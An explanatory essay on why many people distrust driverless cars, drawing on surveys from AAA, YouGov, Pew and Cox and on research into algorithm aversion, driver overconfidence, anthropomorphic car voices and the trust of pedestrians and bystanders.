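The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports on surveys of about 2,000 people a year, who watched a video explaining the levels of automation and then answered questions about each level separately. Over that period, drivers' trust in Level 2 to avoid a crash rose, while their trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. In 2025, 81% were very or extremely concerned that a Level 5 car might malfunction, compared with 47% for Level 2.

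The crash evidence suggests nearly the opposite. Level 2 depends on a kind of supervision that people do badly, while Waymo's Level 4 taxis have the best published safety record. But the drivers were comparing a feature in many new cars with one that nobody can buy, and Level 5 cars don't exist.

The foundation also found 316 drivers who had answered in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Of those who had first preferred Level 5, 57% later chose a lower level, while about half of those who had first preferred Level 0 chose a higher one. The drop from Level 5 is weak evidence of disillusionment, because people who start at the top of a scale can only move down.

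People outside the United States are often reluctant too. On 14 October 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 British adults to choose between taxis of equal cost and convenience, and 85% preferred a human driver and 6% a driverless car. When YouGov polled 1,002 American adults in August 2025, the figures were 78% and 9%. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

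This reluctance varies by place. In a survey by the law firm Kennedys, 55% of people in mainland China were comfortable with driverless taxis, compared with 25% in the United States, 23% in Britain and 15% in Hong Kong, according to London Loves Business' *Britons lag behind rest of world in support for driverless cars*.

Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what people will do. Only 31% of the British respondents were comfortable with driverless trains, although Kennedys' *Britons lag behind rest of world in support for driverless cars* notes that computers have driven trains on London's Victoria Line since the 1960s. The comparison is imperfect because a member of staff still sits in the cab.

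### People who have already ridden in one

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea of riding in one. In Pew's survey, 40% of them said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

Riders chose to ride, though, so the difference doesn't show that riding changed their minds. Pew's figures imply that about 30% of comfortable adults had ridden in a driverless car, compared with about 3% of the rest. Prior comfort alone could explain this if people who were already comfortable were about nine times as likely to ride, which is quite possible for a new service that nobody has to use.

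In a survey by Cox Automotive, which sells services to car dealers, 83% of riders said their opinion had improved, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). This is better evidence that riding changes opinions, but it only covers people who were willing to get in. Someone terrified of the idea might be just as frightened after a first ride.

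Surveys also give different figures for how many Americans have ridden in a driverless car. Cox found that 18% had used a robotaxi, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, while Pew found 5%. Cox's figure is probably too high. Pew's could be low because it asked whether people "ever ride" in a driverless car, and someone who had done so once might say no, but YouGov asked a different question in May 2026 and found only 4%.

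A fairer test would be to offer free rides to randomly chosen people, then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't. Including people who declined would remove most of the effect of self-selection.

### Giving up control

People tend to feel safer when they are in control. In *It Won't Happen to Me*, McKenna (1993) asked drivers to compare their own chance of an accident with the average person's. They thought they were safer than average when driving, but showed little or no optimism about being a passenger. Their optimism therefore seemed to come more from being in control than from a general belief in their own good luck.

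Control can reduce risk. A driver can slow down in fog, for example, while a passenger depends on someone else to do it. But it is a mistake to assume that control alone makes driving safe, since a tired driver with full control of the car may still crash.

In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 American citizens between 1 and 5 May, 81% said they would feel very or somewhat safe as a passenger in a car driven by a person, but only 29% said the same about a driverless car. A passenger has no control in either car, so loss of control can't explain most of the reluctance to be driven by software. People must object to something about the software itself.

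Even a little control may make people more willing to use a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast students' test scores and offered them an imperfect statistical model to help. Participants were considerably more likely to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and how much they could adjust them made little difference.

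A driverless taxi could offer the same kind of control by letting passengers press a button to have the car pull over, or choose between a gentle and a brisk driving style. They would not have to watch the road.

### Thinking oneself a better driver

Many drivers overestimate how well they drive. Svenson (1981), in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, asked American and Swedish students how safely they drove compared with the others taking part. In the American group, 88% put themselves in the safer half, as did 77% of the Swedes, although only half of each group could be right. In 2018, AAA found that eight in ten men rated their driving as better than average (Korosec, 2018, *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars*).

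People who overrate their own driving will also underrate the benefit of letting software drive. In a survey of more than 1,000 British drivers, 73% said they would trust their own judgement more than the systems of a fully self-driving car (Huseyin, 2025, *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows*).

The May survey by YouGov lets us estimate how much this matters. YouGov asked people which was currently safer, a driverless car or an average driver, and then asked them to compare the car with themselves. It also asked which would be safer to meet at a crosswalk.

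| Comparison | The human driver is safer | The driverless car is safer | No difference or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riding with an average person | 65% | 7% | 27% |
| Driving oneself | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| Crossing in front of an average person | 61% | 11% | 27% |

Most people seem to think almost any ordinary driver is safer than the software. If they hesitated mainly because they have a high opinion of their own driving, many more of them should have preferred the human driver in the second row than in the first, but the difference is only seven percentage points.

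Believing that one is safer than average isn't always a mistake, because a few bad drivers can raise the average crash rate a lot. Suppose that 90 of every 100 drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles and the other 10 have 20. These figures are invented, but they give an average close to the human benchmark in Waymo's comparison:

(0.90 × 2) + (0.10 × 20) = 3.8 crashes per million miles

In this example, 90% of drivers really are safer than average. An automated car that crashed as often as the average driver would nearly double their risk. To match them, it would have to crash about 47% less often than the average driver. A sober, careful person is therefore right to want a car that is safer than the average driver. But Waymo's crash rate on city streets is 0.67, about a third of the careful drivers' rate in the example.

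### One mistake by a machine

People may also give up on a machine sooner than on a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this in *Algorithm Aversion*. In some of their experiments, participants forecast how well business students would do and could earn more for accurate forecasts. They chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on a person's judgement. Before choosing, some of them saw how far off the model's forecasts were.

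Participants who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster for the same mistake. Refusing the better forecaster cost the participants money, so it was an error by their own standards.

However, people do not distrust algorithms in every setting. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people often followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The reaction in the earlier experiments therefore seems to depend partly on people having seen the algorithm fail.

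That may help explain why riders and non-riders differ so much. Forecasts are almost always at least slightly wrong, so Dietvorst's participants kept seeing errors. A passenger in a driverless taxi usually sees none, because most trips end without incident. Someone who knows driverless cars only from the news hears about the crashes and the school buses, but not the millions of uneventful trips.

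Harsh judgement after a single mistake can sometimes be reasonable, because every car with the same software may repeat it. Suppose that a new fleet is equally likely to be safe, with one serious crash per 10 million km, or dangerous, with one per million km. If it has exactly one crash in its first million km, the probability that it is dangerous becomes:

e^(−1) ÷ (e^(−1) + 0.1 × e^(−0.1)) ≈ 80%

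One crash should therefore worry people a lot when the fleet is new. After 100 million km with 10 crashes, an eleventh should hardly change anyone's opinion, since a dangerous fleet would have had about 100 by then. It is a mistake to ignore that record and judge the cars only by the latest headline. An unusual mistake by a car can still matter, though, if it reveals a fault that engineers didn't know about.

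### How much safer people want the car to be

Among Americans who have never used a robotaxi, 64% told Cox they would want one to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, according to Marketplace. In three experiments with 4,566 people, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (*How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, 2021) found that people would hesitate to adopt automated cars unless the cars met extremely high safety standards. They traced this to people's belief that they drive better than average and to their aversion to algorithms, and found both hard to overcome. They suggested that advocates of the cars may be wrong to emphasize safety so much.

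The right safety standard depends on the decision. A passenger should compare an automated car with the driver she would otherwise have, who may be much better than average, while a regulator should compare it with all the driving it would replace. So a fleet with 20% fewer crashes than average could be a bad choice for a careful driver but still save lives across a city.

Waiting for much safer automated cars can also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled US road deaths under different policies for allowing these cars on the road. Allowing them when they were 10% safer than the average driver generally saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars would keep improving and that people would use them. If an early crash frightened people away for years, as the experiments on algorithm aversion suggest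 it might, some of that benefit would be lost.

For city taxis, the dispute about the standard may matter less now, because 82% fewer injury crashes would count as "significantly safer" by almost any definition. But only 21% of the Americans in YouGov's May survey thought widespread use of driverless cars would reduce deaths and injuries, while 34% expected an increase.

### What passengers lose when the driver goes

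Some people might reject a driverless car even if they believed it was safer, because they would miss having a human driver. A patient may want a nurse who cares about her, and a child may work harder for a teacher he likes. In those jobs, this emotional tie, or affective bond, is part of what makes the service good, so a machine that gave the correct injection would still provide less than a caring nurse.

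The bond between a passenger and a bus driver is much weaker. She doesn't know his name, may never see his face, and doesn't speak to him. She relies on his licence, his employer and the fact that buses rarely crash. If a computer drove the bus equally well, she would seem to lose very little.

Passengers' opinions partly support this view. When YouGov asked about driverless taxis, 34% of people listed the lack of social interaction as an advantage and 27% listed it as a disadvantage. The most popular advantage was not having to tip. People also listed a lower risk of harm from a human driver (29%) and less discrimination (25%) as advantages.

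But a driver can matter to passengers who feel no affection for him, partly because he shares their danger. He may die too if he drives into a lorry, so they know he has a strong reason not to, even if they know nothing else about him. Software can't be hurt in a crash, and the engineers who wrote it aren't in the car.

A driver's sharing the danger with passengers is a sensible reason to trust a stranger at the wheel, but it discourages recklessness more than it prevents drowsiness or a moment's distraction. It also protects cyclists less, because a driver can hit one without being hurt. A company that could lose its permit has a strong reason to prevent such crashes, even though its managers don't risk their lives.

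A driver also helps passengers. Someone who feels ill can ask the driver to stop, and the driver may notice that an old man hasn't reached his seat. In the YouGov survey, 49% listed the lack of human assistance as a disadvantage of driverless taxis. Remote staff could provide some of this help by voice, but they can't lift a wheelchair or step between two passengers who are fighting. Losing this help is a real drawback that has little to do with crashes. A bus company might reasonably keep an attendant aboard to provide it.

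Forgiveness is harder to replace. A driver who has hurt someone can understand what he did, regret it and ask to be forgiven. Software can produce an apology, but we have no reason to think it regrets anything. The people who built or ran the car can apologise, and an injured person may find that better than nothing. But she may not know whom to forgive, especially if hundreds of employees each contributed a little to the crash. This problem resembles that of answerability, and it is a reason for the company to send a named person to meet her. But the difficulty of forgiving is a weak reason to prefer a human driver if he is several times as likely to injure her.

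These considerations concern what a driver can do and take responsibility for, so they can apply even when there is almost no affection between him and his passengers. The comparison with nurses and teachers is also complicated by the personal connection some passengers have with their drivers. A child who takes the same school bus every day may know the driver well, and a lonely passenger may look forward to talking with a taxi driver.

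### Felt trust and judged competence

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of trust, which Zhang, Yang and Robert (2021), in *From the Head or the Heart?*, call cognitive and affective. Cognitive trust rests on good reasons to think someone is reliable. Affective trust rests on an emotional bond, and includes genuine concern for the other person and a belief that the concern is mutual. By that definition, few passengers have affective trust in a bus driver, and anyone who had it in a car would be mistaken, because a car can't be concerned about them.

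People's feelings about a machine may still affect whether they use it. *From the Head or the Heart?* cites research by Madsen and Gregor from 2000, in which affective trust, the kind based on feelings, was the strongest indicator of people's overall trust in a computer system that helped them make decisions. The paper only proposes an experiment on cars, to test whether explanations before or after a manoeuvre affect cognitive and affective trust differently. It reports little or no earlier work that measured the two separately in automated cars.

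Research on ambulances provides some indirect evidence. Winter and colleagues found that people were less willing to ride in an automated ambulance than in one with a human driver, and that their feelings partly explained the difference (cited in Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*). Ambulance patients are frightened and depend on strangers, so the result may exaggerate how much feelings matter on an ordinary trip.

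Yamazoe and Yamaguchi asked 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine working aboard an automated ambulance, first on a routine trip and then on an emergency call. For the emergency, the staff trusted the ambulance less, felt more anxious and were less willing to ride. Ten wrote about the difficulty of emergency driving or the need for human judgement, and nine doubted that the system could do what was required.

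These answers look more like judgements of competence than signs of a missing bond, because an emergency makes the driving harder without changing who or what is driving. But the sample was small, and only one of the 34 people had ridden in a highly automated car. Everyone also answered about the routine trip first, which may have encouraged them to contrast the emergency with it.

Evidence of safe driving should eventually reduce people's reluctance if it comes mostly from doubts about the software's competence. A carmaker might do better by making the car more likeable if the reluctance is mostly about feeling. A researcher could test which explanation is right by telling passengers how rarely a car crashes and counting how many accept the figures but still refuse to get in.

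### A car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) tested whether people trust a car more when it seems more human. They put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some used a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and some used an identical automated car with a woman's voice and the name Iris.

People trusted an automated car named Iris more than a nameless one. When the researchers staged a crash that was clearly another driver's fault, people in Iris were more relaxed and blamed the car less than people in the nameless car did. *From the Head or the Heart?* reports a similar effect of speech in another study, where adding spoken messages to an automated car raised every kind of trust that Forster and colleagues measured.

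Both automated cars drove the same way, so the extra trust in Iris came from something unrelated to safety. Whether it was too much depends on how much people trusted the car to begin with. Someone who wrongly thinks a safe car is dangerous may form a more accurate opinion after hearing a friendly voice, even though the voice gives her no evidence.

Suppose giving a car a voice increases the share of people willing to ride in it from 40% to 60%, regardless of how safe the car is. Adding the voice then prevents injuries if the car crashes half as often as the drivers it replaces, but causes them if the car crashes twice as often. A company with an unsafe car has just as much reason to add the voice as a company with a safe one, and perhaps more.

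Overtrust is most dangerous at Level 2, where it leads the supervisor to stop watching the car. A warm voice could make that worse. Spoken warnings are useful at Level 2, but they don't need a personality. At Level 4, the passenger has no driving to do, so overtrust matters mainly when she decides whether to get in, fasten her seat belt or report something odd.

Carmakers could test whether a car's voice helps passengers judge its safety by trying the voice in two simulated cars, one much safer than the other. If passengers came to trust both cars more, the voice would be raising trust without helping them tell which car was safer. A better feature would raise trust in the safe car and lower it in the dangerous one. A display of the pedestrians the car has detected might do this, because a passenger could see when the car had missed one. Having the car say how certain it is could also help,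 if its stated confidence were reliably lower when it was more likely to be wrong.

Another concern is that people may blame a car too little if it has a name. In the simulated crash, they were right not to blame Iris, because another driver caused it. But if a name also made people more lenient about the car's own mistakes, the company would benefit from sympathy that nobody meant to give it.

### What happens to other people on the road

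Coeckelbergh, who based his case for explanation on the people a machine affects, also considers how automation changes what its user notices. He argues that to act responsibly, a driver must have control, know what she is doing, and also see other people as people to whom she owes something.

Ordinary cars already make this difficult, in his view, because speed and metal hide the people inside. A driver sees a car being driven aggressively and forgets that a worried parent may be at the wheel. When the car drives itself, its user becomes a passenger, loses her driving skills and may stop paying attention to anyone outside. Other road users can't easily tell what the car will do. They may treat it as a mere thing or respond to it almost as if it were a person, but it can't recognise them in return.

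His account is an analysis of experience, so it doesn't measure how often any of this happens. The problem he describes is also less worrying for a passenger than for a driver. Someone reading on a train doesn't notice the people waiting at a level crossing, and nobody thinks she has failed them, because somebody else has taken responsibility for their safety. In a driverless taxi, the company has to take that responsibility, and its engineers must think about pedestrians they will never meet.

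The argument has more force at Levels 2 and 3, where a person may have to start driving again at short notice. She then has to regain both her awareness of where the other cars are and her concern for people she could hit, such as a child standing between two parked vans.

Pedestrians often look for eye contact or a wave from the driver before they step into the road. A driverless car can't return a glance, though it could signal that it has detected someone. In YouGov's May survey, 62% of people said they would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, compared with 26% in a city without them.

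### When reluctance is a good reason

People who fear driverless taxis are mistaken about the risk if they think the taxis crash more often than the drivers they would replace and evidence from the same streets shows otherwise. For most Americans, though, no such evidence exists. YouGov asked whether driverless cars or human drivers were "currently" safer without naming a company or a place, so someone who thought of a snowy road in Minnesota had good reason to prefer a human driver. People can also be more cautious than the evidence requires without ignoring it.

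Other objections would remain even if everyone accepted the crash figures. In a survey of 4,631 American adults, 85% expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs and 46% expected a wider income gap, according to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026). The answers date from late 2021, according to HealthDay's *Most Americans say they don’t trust driverless cars* (2026), but in May 2026 people still listed job losses as often as technical faults among the disadvantages of driverless taxis. In the 2025 survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 68% were very or extremely concerned about hacking of Level 5 cars and 61% about privacy. These are reasons to regulate the cars or compensate drivers, and a city could reasonably weigh them against the injuries that automation would prevent.

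Someone who simply dislikes being driven by software doesn't need a reason to refuse a ride. Her refusal counts against forcing people to use automated cars, but gives her no right to stop others from using them. Refusing can also put other people at risk, such as the pedestrians along her route if she drives home tired because she distrusts an automated taxi.

In a 2026 poll, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The group campaigns for stricter rules, so it had an interest in the result. But bystanders have a stronger claim than passengers to be consulted, because a passenger can accept a risk in return for a convenient trip, while a child crossing the road gets no ride and can't opt out.

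People have never consented individually to human drivers either. Society requires those drivers to pass a test, hold a licence and carry insurance, and bystanders could reasonably ask for something similar from software. In the same poll, 61% said minimum government safety rules for the companies would deal with their worries. A regulator could set such rules before a fleet arrives, and publish separate crash figures for pedestrians, cyclists and children.
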